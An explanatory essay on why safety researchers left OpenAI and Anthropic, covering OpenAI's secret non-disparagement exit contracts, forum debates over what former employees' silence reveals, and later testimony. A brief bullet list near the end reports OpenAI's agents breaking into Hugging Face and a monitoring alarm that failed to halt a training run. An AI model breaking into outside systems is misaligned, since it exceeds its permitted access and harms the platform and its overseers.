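# Quiet and loud resignation from AI labs: the debate among rationalists and effective altruists

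## How did safety staff leave OpenAI before 2024, and what kept them quiet?

LessWrong is an online forum that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and its users discuss rationality and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Effective Altruism Forum serves a related movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them treat AI risk as a high priority. Both sites have close ties to the safety staff of the leading AI companies, who work to make AI systems safe or plan for their risks. Some of them post on the forums under their own names, and former colleagues argue with them in the comments. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, sat for a time on the board of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT.

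An employee who resigns quietly gives no public reasons, or offers only thanks and good wishes, while one who resigns loudly criticises the company in public, with or without specific facts. The terms describe only what outsiders hear, so a person can resign quietly after years of bitter argument inside the company. The largest early departure from OpenAI seems to have followed this pattern.

### The departures of 2020 and 2021

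On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which would probably involve less product development and more research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come" and that the company's focus on research, especially on safety, "has never been stronger". The company also published Amodei's remarks to a staff meeting earlier that month, in which he thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work, and spoke of a shared goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Neither man gave a reason for the split.

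Later reporting describes a much less friendly departure that December. The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book, published his account in *The Atlantic* in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary of it, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), OpenAI's policy head Jack Clark had just written in the meeting's chat that he loved everyone when his screen went black. OpenAI had removed seven departing employees from the call. It also revoked their email and Slack access and remotely locked their laptops. The seven had been planning their own company in a secret Slack group, including which researchers to take with them and how many chips they would need. They called their talks with OpenAI "The Divorce". The talks covered how many employees and which research materials the group could take, how long each side would refrain from poaching, and whether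 either side could criticize the other publicly.

Readers on LessWrong knew none of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, opened the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* on the day of the announcement and asked whether anyone knew what the new project was. Clark and Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), had announced on Twitter that they were leaving too. One reader wrote that these departures made them more inclined to think OpenAI was making AI risk worse. They were most uncertain about what Paul Christiano and his team would do. Christiano led the work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Another commenter soon reported that Christiano had left as well. Someone wondered in reply what alignment research remained at OpenAI, and another person pointed out that the company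 had recently hired Jan Leike to lead it.

In the rest of the thread, readers pieced together who was leaving from tweets, LinkedIn profiles and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. They named Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. A later visitor noted that about 90% of the people discussed now worked for Anthropic, the company that Amodei's group founded in 2021. Nobody had told these readers why people were leaving, so they lowered their opinion of OpenAI based on who was leaving. Their evidence was also consistent with a group of ambitious researchers simply wanting their own company.

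Readers were still arguing in 2022 about how much safety capacity OpenAI had lost, after a LessWrong post gave a reassuring count. At the time of the split, the main alignment team, excluding interpretability, had seven members. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and none at Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the count was literally true but misleading. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety and then worked in other roles, including engineering. Amodei took a good part of that group with him. Others left because they had become less hopeful about doing safety research there without him, and went to other organisations or, like Christiano, set up on their own.

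Another commenter listed what a count of the team left out. The team had lost its leader, Christiano. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the two executives who had overseen or guided its work, had gone to Anthropic, and so had the head of interpretability and the policy director. But OpenAI had since hired Leike, Richard Ngo and Kokotajlo. The commenter warned readers not to assume that anyone on the list had criticisms of OpenAI, and added that staff often cannot discuss personnel matters, so a lack of corrections would not show that the list was right. The post's author then added a note that the count did not fully describe the split. Habryka's side had the stronger argument. Job titles are a poor measure of safety capacity when the person setting the research direction has a different title, and the count did not include the Amodeis.

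### The founders' later explanations

For years the usual explanation of the split was safety. In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) still wrote in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter and Altman's biographer, complicated this account the same year. According to The Decoder's summary of her investigation, she found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also a history of personal slights and power struggles, particularly between Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

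Amodei gave his own account of leaving to Bloomberg's Emily Chang in June 2026. In the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he agrees that there were disagreements over safety but says "that alone is not sufficient to leave", noting that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He says it was hard to stay because he felt that he could not trust someone, that their values were not what they claimed, and that he was seeing "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty". Business Today (2026) still reported the interview as a story about safety and governance concerns, although Amodei had given more weight to distrust than to disagreements over safety.

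He also defended how he left, asking "Why argue with someone" when you neither share their vision nor trust them. In his view, each side should do its own thing, and the market and public opinion would judge between them. This is a coherent reason for founders to leave quietly, because they can make their case publicly by running a rival company. It applies less to researchers who leave without starting one.

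Most of the checkable reasons for leaving came through Roose. According to 龙's summary in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, his article traces the distrust to a 2017 fundraising idea known as the "Countries Plan". Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had discussed an auction in which the United States and other major governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to them and other executives that the plan could worsen an arms race and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI's spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei later began to record times when he believed Altman had misled him. In one case, Altman sent him a list of customers approved for the private test of GPT-3, and Amodei then said he had found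 a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

Amodei had a commercial interest in this story by 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which To Vima republished, describes an internal brand strategy that casts Anthropic as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and reports that Amodei likened OpenAI to a tobacco company. That is some reason to doubt his recollections. There is less reason to doubt his 2017 email, which he wrote three years before he left, when he had no competitor to promote. The LessWrong reader of December 2020 was largely right to guess that something was wrong between the people who left and OpenAI's leadership. But the public waited more than five years for the details, and the thread had not raised the reason Amodei now puts first.

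### OpenAI's exit contract

In May 2024 outsiders learned that former OpenAI staff had a contractual reason to stay quiet. OpenAI's contract combined three restrictions. A non-disclosure agreement forbids the signer to share confidential information, such as trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. A gag clause forbids the signer to reveal that the agreement exists. The discussion that followed was hard to follow, and one LessWrong commenter asked people to stop writing "NDA" because it could mean either of the first two.

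Kelsey Piper (2024) broke the story in Vox on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The central passage, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, describes an agreement that banned signers from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

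Her reporting and the documents she obtained show how the contract worked, step by step:

1. New employees received much of their pay as profit participation units, a form of equity that they could sell only in sales that OpenAI hosted. The paperwork at hiring required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel the units. In common legal usage a general release is just a waiver of claims, and the people Piper spoke to had given the line little thought.
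2. When they left, OpenAI handed them the actual release. It was a long contract with the non-disparagement term, a ban on "interference" with the company's business relationships, and a confidentiality clause that covered the release itself.
3. A separation letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes, repeated that leavers had to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In some cases OpenAI demanded a signature within seven days and discouraged the leaver from consulting a lawyer, though it extended the deadline when people pushed back.
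4. When leavers objected to the threat of cancellation, the company threatened to shut them out of future sales instead. Equity that nobody can sell has little practical value.

New recruits saw only the words "general release", and the gag clause stopped the people who knew what those words meant from warning them. This lasted until 2024, when Kokotajlo refused to sign.

Altman replied the day after Piper's first story. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", he wrote, adding that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's. But a threat can keep people silent even if no one carries it out. He also said, as Gizmodo quotes him, that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". On 22 May Piper published leaked company documents that cast doubt on this. They included incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that, according to Business Insider, bear Altman's signature. Jason Kwon, the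 chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay "is on me". Yet Hasnain notes that Kwon's signature is on the separation letter with the 60-day demand. A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause, but the letter stated the condition in plain language.

OpenAI then announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Some LessWrong readers doubted that the letters were legally binding or had reached everyone, and noted that they did not mention access to future sales. Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident"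 the releases were widespread. Around half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get a letter, but OpenAI released them if they asked in writing.

This contract may have silenced the people who left in 2020, since it was already in use by then. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024) dates the exit agreements to at least 2017, and Kwon said the equity provision was in force from 2019. But OpenAI did not impose the agreement on everyone. Piper pointed out that the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who moved to DeepMind in 2019, never received one. Senior people could also negotiate a mutual agreement, in which the company promised not to disparage them either, and OpenAI's release did not cover those. Piper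 counted Sutskever among the people with mutual agreements. Piper and a former OpenAI employee both thought Anthropic's leaders probably had them too, though neither presented it as confirmed. Their guess is plausible, given what the two sides discussed during "The Divorce". Amodei's remarks about dishonesty in June 2026 suggest that any such promise had lapsed by then, or that neither side cared to enforce it.

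### Anthropic's own agreements

In mid-2024 Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic, too, had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret, and had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to do so. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

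Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who left OpenAI in 2020, replied for the company that it had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had come to believe this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them.

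Habryka objected to that word, saying the agreements he had seen were not unclear, since they expressly forbade signers to mention them. A former employee who left in 2022 confirmed that their own agreement had included this ban, and said Anthropic had now released them from it. McCandlish then wrote that the company was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Habryka pressed McCandlish to confirm outright that it had.

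One commenter with experience of running a startup defended Anthropic. Both severance templates the commenter had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, so lawyers may have included them without any intent to hide safety problems. Severance is also usually a few weeks' or months' extra salary, which a leaver who wants to speak can decline, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away what people already owned. This is a strong argument that Anthropic's leavers faced less pressure, but it does not address secrecy, because a gag clause misleads outsiders however small the payment. Anthropic lifted the secrecy for everyone who had signed, but McCandlish added that it would continue to honour its mutual agreements, the same exception that OpenAI had made.

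## What does a former employee's silence tell outsiders?

In May 2024, shortly before Piper's story about the exit contract, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders posted a short notice on LessWrong. He wrote that he had spent three years at the company, ending up on Superalignment, the team meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He listed his projects, said he had managed four people, and gave the date of his resignation, 15 February. When a reader asked what had prompted him to post this now, he replied, "No comment".

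He posted the same notice on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name William_S, and again answered "no comment" when someone else asked about his motives for posting. Back on LessWrong, Habryka asked whether William_S had signed an NDA on leaving, and said he would take another "no comment", or no reply, as a probable yes. Gwern thought the matter was already settled, because former OpenAI staff had repeatedly gone quiet when asked about NDAs. It was "safe to infer", Gwern wrote, that they had signed one with a gag clause, presumably tied to their equity. Piper's reporting soon confirmed this. But another LessWrong user believed Gwern had known about the agreements for a while, so the inference may not have been based on silence alone.

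Habryka had also pointed out that the US labour board had ruled against severance agreements that forbid signers to reveal that the agreement exists. Someone replied that the ruling seemed to exclude managers, so it might not protect Saunders. A commenter who said they were a lawyer added that even an invalid agreement can keep a person quiet, because fighting it costs thousands of dollars and may drag old friends and colleagues into court.

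Other readers doubted that a gag clause could explain how little had leaked. One guessed that nobody had conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, only "a lot of more subtle problems that add up to leaving". People often notice that a company's incentives encourage bad outcomes before they can explain what is wrong, and OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 without naming one clear offence.

Another reader suggested that there might be nothing to leak, and that Saunders and the others had left over ordinary office politics. Someone replied that in that case they could reassure people by writing that they had seen nothing alarming, and they had not done so. This is a fairly good reply, since a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism but allows reassurance. However, people who leave over office politics seldom think to publish a statement about AI risk.

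The most optimistic reader argued that nobody who expected AI to transform the world within a year would guard their equity or worry about lawsuits. This reader gave "negligible odds" to that happening in under three years, because the people who had left were being cautious. Someone objected that OpenAI's own staff did not know how long it would take, so their behaviour could not show when it would happen.

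### Two inferences from the same silence

These readers were trying to infer from the same two words both whether Saunders was under a gag clause and whether he had something bad to say about OpenAI. Silence can be strong evidence of a gag clause even when it is almost no evidence that the person has something bad to say. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. The numbers below are illustrative, as nobody has measured these rates.

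A former employee's "no comment" can be evidence of a gag clause. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a leaver is under one. Suppose also that 95% of gagged leavers answer "no comment" when asked, and that 20% of other leavers do the same because they are private or cautious. Out of 1,000 leavers, 475 of the 500 who are gagged and 100 of the 500 who are not would give no comment. The chance that a silent leaver is gagged is therefore 475 out of 575, or about 83%.

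Silence suggests that a former employee signed a restrictive agreement, because someone who hadn't could easily end the speculation by saying so. The inference gets stronger as more former employees decline to comment, which is why Gwern could be so confident. If OpenAI gives every departing employee the same contract, and they decide separately whether to answer, then after a second "no comment" there is about a 96% chance that the contract restricts what they can say.

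Suppose that 30% of leavers have serious criticisms of the company, and that among leavers who are free to speak, 40% of the critics and 90% of the rest keep quiet. Out of 1,000 such leavers, 750 would then be silent, and 120 of those (16%) would be critics. Silence from someone free to speak is therefore mildly good news about the company, because it lowers the chance that they have serious criticisms from 30% to 16%.

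A gag clause changes this because it silences critics and non-critics at nearly the same rate. If 95% of 300 gagged critics and 97% of 700 gagged non-critics say nothing, 285 of the 964 silent people are critics, so the probability that a silent person is a critic stays near 30%.

| What the outsider wants to know | Before the silence | Silent if the answer is yes | Silent if the answer is no | After the silence |
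|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this leaver gagged? | 50% | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Does a free leaver have serious criticisms? | 30% | 40% | 90% | 16% |
| Does a gagged leaver have serious criticisms? | 30% | 95% | 97% | 30% |

An outsider who learns of a gag clause should therefore stop feeling reassured by the silence. In this example, their estimate returns from 16% to 30%, or to about 28% if they are only 83% sure of the gag. They need other evidence to go above 30%.

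### Zvi Mowshowitz's argument

On 14 May 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI together with Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and then backed his return, and "where is Ilya?" had since become a running joke. In a warm farewell, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe ..." under Altman and its other leaders. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

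The LessWrong thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* began with the remark that the reasons were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". One reader thought it was obvious that Sutskever left because he did not want Altman in charge. Others noted that he left almost exactly six months after the vote to fire Altman, which might mean a notice period, and a day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Perhaps he had waited to see the work finished, or the company had wanted the launch to drown out the news. Another reader thought his praise for OpenAI meant either that he had given in to pressure or that he was not especially worried about the company and mainly wanted to start his new project.

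Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long round-ups of AI news, collected the reactions in *OpenAI: Exodus* on 20 May, after Leike had publicly explained why he left and Piper had revealed the contract. Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months: Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov and Ryan Lowe. He noted that Superalignment had about 20 people, though not all seven had been on that team.

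He wrote that he was reacting to "the costly signal of leaving OpenAI" more than to the cryptic messages or the silences. A costly signal is credible because the person sending it sacrifices something. A safety researcher who quits a leading lab gives up colleagues, computing power and a say in what the company does, and few would do that lightly. In the worked example, this is a reason to start from a figure above 30%, whatever the researcher says after leaving.

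Mowshowitz then turned to the contract. Before Piper's story, an outsider could reasonably have thought that if things were very bad at OpenAI, some of the many people who had left would have said so publicly. Once the contract was public, their silence was no longer strong evidence that nothing was wrong, which justifies the move from 16% back to 30%.

When everyone signs a gag clause, outsiders can infer very little from it about what any one signer would have said, so he went too far when he wrote that the practice "forces us to assume the worst". He also argued that a company willing to use such rare and aggressive terms probably has something to hide. The terms are some evidence of OpenAI's attitude to criticism, but weaker evidence of a particular secret, because the company gave the same paperwork to staff who had nothing to do with safety.

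Mowshowitz's count should also be discounted somewhat, because people who are dismissed aren't signaling anything by leaving. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had noted that OpenAI forced out one Superalignment researcher, possibly for political reasons. Mowshowitz also asked three chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety. On average, over 70% of those named had left, which he called "enemy action".

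A reader asked what the comparison group was. They put the same question to one of the chatbots about people working on AGI capabilities, meaning making the models more powerful, and found that 60% of them had left too. On a list of ten names, the gap between 60% and 70% is one person. The lists were also a poor guide to departures since November because they included Amodei and Christiano, who had left more than three years earlier. The reader still found the departures alarming, and the count of seven in six months does not depend on the chatbots. But Mowshowitz gave no figure for how many other researchers had quit over the same period.

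The main objection to seeing the departures as a bad sign was that people who foresaw a catastrophe would surely break a contract to prevent it. One Twitter user mocked the idea that the obvious response to your company endangering humanity is to "resign and post cryptic tweets about it". Mowshowitz partly agreed. He wrote that if the former employees had thought a specific development was about to destroy humanity, they would presumably have broken their agreements, unless they thought it would do no good. One reader saw some good news in this, because it made the very shortest timelines less likely.

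But he was worried that OpenAI would eventually handle AGI irresponsibly, and insiders do not know when AGI will arrive. Anyone who breaks a contract to raise the alarm bears all the consequences now, for a warning that may be years early and may change nothing. This is a good answer to the objection, which only rules out a belief that disaster is both certain and close. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% within a decade has good reason to resign, but much less reason to risk financial ruin to publish a blog post.

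### Non-disparagement canaries

Silence tells outsiders little when a contract forbids criticism, so one remedy is to find out which former employees are bound by one. On 30 May 2024 aysja published a list of former OpenAI staff and invited anyone who was free to criticise the company to say so. More than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, and at first only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. The list included people who had since gone into AI policy or safety testing, such as Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung at its British counterpart. aysja thought it was hard to trust someone to evaluate an AI company while a contract might forbid them to criticise it.

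The name comes from the warrant canary. Some internet companies post a notice that they have never received a secret government order to hand over user data. If an order arrives, the company takes the notice down, and readers can infer that it received one. The legal theory is that the US government can much more easily forbid a company to speak than force it to lie.

A non-disparagement canary works without a notice posted in advance. If former employees Bob and Joe announce that they are not bound by non-disparagement agreements, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous. One commenter observed that the legal theory behind warrant canaries does not carry over, because a private contract can require speech as well as forbid it, and future agreements might take canaries into account. The commenter still expected the scheme to work, finding it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for not falsely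 claiming to be free of such an agreement.

In the worked example, canaries lower the share of free people who stay quiet. If that share falls from 20% to 5%, a "no comment" makes a gag 95% likely. If the share is 90%, a "no comment" makes a gag only 51% likely, barely above the outsider's initial 50%. The situation in June 2024 was much closer to the 90% case. Piper replied to aysja that the overwhelming majority of people who had received a release email had made no immediate public comment.

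Former OpenAI employees had several reasons for not announcing that the company had released them from their agreements not to criticise it. One wanted to announce his release but noticed that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism and not the ban on mentioning the agreement. He asked the company for permission and got it, but wondered how many others had given up. Jacob Hilton, who had also been subject to the agreement, thought that some people feared retaliation, some were taking their time, and most did not want their names attached to a controversy. Many had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway, so they did not think their release was news.

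Beth Barnes, who runs research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had also signed the agreement. She recalled assuming that it surely didn't cover reasonable criticism, and did not remember ever worrying about the financial penalties. In her experience, researchers kept quiet more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, the fear that a lab would stop collaborating or make life harder for their friends there, and the wish to be seen as neutral experts. All of these pressures remain after a lab releases someone from non-disparagement, so even when the canary shows that a person is free to speak, their silence may mean little. If these pressures keep 75% of free critics quiet, rather than the 40% assumed earlier, silence from a free person lowers the chance that they have serious criticism only from 30% to 26%.

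Hilton and aysja also disagreed about the people in policy jobs. Hilton thought it unfair to accuse anyone of a serious breach of trust without evidence that the contract had affected their work. aysja asked how anyone could get such evidence, when a person obeying the contract looks exactly like a person with no complaints. Another commenter described a possible case. Someone in a position of trust has to assess OpenAI and says something bland. Later it emerges that they withheld something bad because of the agreement and not because of ordinary confidentiality.

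Some readers tried to weaken the contracts themselves. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* led to a discussion of free legal help. A sceptic said that former OpenAI staff could afford their own lawyers. A supporter replied that a public legal case against the contracts would make people more willing to speak, including people who would never think to hire a lawyer.

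### What Saunders and Sutskever said later

Saunders soon spoke out, signing an open letter in June 2024 with other current and former employees of AI companies. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they called OpenAI reckless but gave few details.

Saunders (2024) gave the details on 17 September in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*. He told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He added that the Superalignment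 team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

The reader who had guessed at many subtle problems came closest. Saunders gave several reasons for concern but, apart from the security flaws, no single damning fact. Office politics does not fit his account. His testimony does not contradict the optimist's guess, since the shortest time to AGI he told the senators was plausible was three years. Piper's documents show that the gag agreement existed, but Saunders's written testimony does not make clear whether he had signed it.

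Sutskever took longer, and he spoke because a lawsuit required it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its conversion to a for-profit business, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had thought they should fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

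Ilya Sutskever tried to remove Altman for dishonesty six months before he wrote, in May 2024, that he was confident in OpenAI under Altman. He may have changed his mind, but Fortune (2026) reports that he supported Altman's return for a different reason, to keep the company from being destroyed. He also conceded in the deposition that much of the memo came second-hand from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. Even so, readers who took his farewell as a sign that he had no serious complaints would have been badly misled.

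Sutskever's financial stake was a reason to discount his farewell from the start. Gwern had guessed that billions of dollars might depend on how Sutskever left, and Sutskever testified that his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. Piper had also counted him among the people with mutual non-disparagement agreements. Such an agreement allows praise but forbids criticism, so praise from someone bound by one is even less informative than silence from someone free to criticize.

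Sutskever's case comes close to the evidence that the commenter on aysja's post had asked for, but nobody has shown that the agreement held him back, as opposed to confidentiality, loyalty, or a wish to be left alone with his new company. When Musk's lawyer asked why he had left, he said that he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better. That matches his farewell post, but not Saunders's claim that Superalignment's leaders resigned after a struggle for resources. Leike's public statement fits Saunders's account much better. Someone can have serious criticisms of a company and still leave mainly for another reason. The reader who thought Sutskever must be either under pressure or keen on his project had not allowed for both.

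We can't tell from these two cases how many of the others who left silently have similar things to say. A Senate subcommittee looks for witnesses with concerns, and Musk's lawyers wanted Sutskever because he had tried to fire Altman. Most of the people on aysja's list have never had to answer such questions.

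## Do departing safety staff owe the public their reasons?

Outsiders usually learn only as much about a resignation as the person leaving chooses to publish. Leike and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and David Robinson left OpenAI that October. All four commented publicly on why they left, but outsiders could check very little of what Kokotajlo and Sharma wrote.

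### What four leavers told the public

Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned, without thanks or good wishes. James Miller, whose reaction Mowshowitz collected, thought Leike must have known readers would assume from the omission that he was under an NDA and believed OpenAI was heading for catastrophe.

Leike explained his resignation on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for "quite some time", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Someone else on the team made this complaint checkable by telling TechCrunch that OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power and then often refused requests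 for a fraction of that. Leike mentioned neither the promise nor Altman. Even so, Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", an admission that a one-line resignation would not have drawn from him.

Kokotajlo gave his reason for leaving in one sentence, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He told LessWrong readers that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company later, did not yet know what he would want to say, and was a bit scared of media attention. When someone asked what "hypothetical" concerns might lead a person in his position to quit, one commenter named a change to OpenAI's charter that allowed military work, and another pointed out that the charter had not changed. Vague reasons make such mistakes more likely. Kokotajlo did use his freedom to criticise within months, telling Fortune (2024)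 in August that resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety researchers.

Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote a long farewell to his colleagues and then posted it on X. Hawley (2026) reprinted it in *A 'World in Peril'*. Sharma warned that "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI and bioweapons, put the world in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, at Anthropic and in society. He also thanked his colleagues warmly and said he hoped to explore a poetry degree.

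Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called Sharma's resignation letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The Decoder still read it as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. Sharma does mention constant pressure at Anthropic "to set aside what matters most", but he never says that things had got worse there, and he makes much the same complaint about himself. His colleagues may have known which pressures he meant, but other readers had to guess. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, was much more specific. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), she named the company's advertising strategy and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users.

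Robinson went furthest. In an essay for *The Atlantic* he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* gives the most useful details:

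- After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, the company tightened its security, and the defences soon failed again.
- A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down. Someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.
- In three and a half years Robinson had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

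*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Outsiders can ask OpenAI whether an alarm now stops a training run automatically, but they can't base a comparable question to Anthropic on Sharma's letter.

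### The case for a duty

If a lab loses control of a powerful system, the harm may reach people who never used the lab's products and had no say in building the system. Those people depend on insiders to learn that anything is wrong. Saunders and 12 other current and former AI company employees made this argument in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes a passage in which they doubted that the companies could all be relied on to share what they knew. Without effective government oversight of the companies, they wrote, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

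Silence can also give false comfort, as aysja had complained, and some safety staff had reassured the public just by working at OpenAI. One LessWrong commenter thought the Superalignment team existed to make OpenAI look careful, and was glad that the resignations had exposed this. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, had been thinking of writing a post on how to tell when a company is exploiting your alignment work for "safety-washing", but joked that it felt less urgent after Leike's statement.

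Most of this shows that speaking out is good, which is a weaker claim than that departing staff have a duty to do it. The letter's signers asked for the freedom to warn the public and did not say that anyone had to use it. Mowshowitz wrote that he wanted to "deeply thank" Leike for his explanation, which is how people usually respond to a favour. An argument from the stakes alone would also prove too much, because it would oblige current employees, who know more than those who left, to publish as well.

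The argument from false comfort is better, because it concerns an impression that the leaver helped to create. Leike had led a team that OpenAI presented as evidence of its seriousness, and the company had publicly promised the team computing power. When OpenAI deprived the team of resources, he had a reason to correct the record that an engineer unknown outside the company would not have had. The argument also counts more against false reassurance than against silence, so Sutskever's confident farewell is harder to defend than Saunders's "no comment".

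### What Kokotajlo's refusal cost him

Kokotajlo had kept his freedom by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit contract, though he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He estimated that the equity he gave up would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI soon promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, but he could not have known that when he refused. Jacob Coxon also gave up equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of it vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

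One LessWrong commenter asked whether giving up the money had been worth it, assuming Kokotajlo would otherwise have donated it to good causes. Kokotajlo said he didn't know. Habryka said he would be very surprised if it wasn't worth it. He thought that signing an NDA with a major AI developer, especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably disqualify a person from any leading role in AI safety, particularly in policy. He also thought Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing such work, which few other people could do.

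Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed about NDAs. He had signed at least three with OpenAI, one when he worked there for a month, one for an event and one for a talk he gave there. They did not stop him from discussing what he had learned elsewhere. He thought non-disparagement agreements were much worse, and that signing a secret one should probably disqualify people from roles in which others might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

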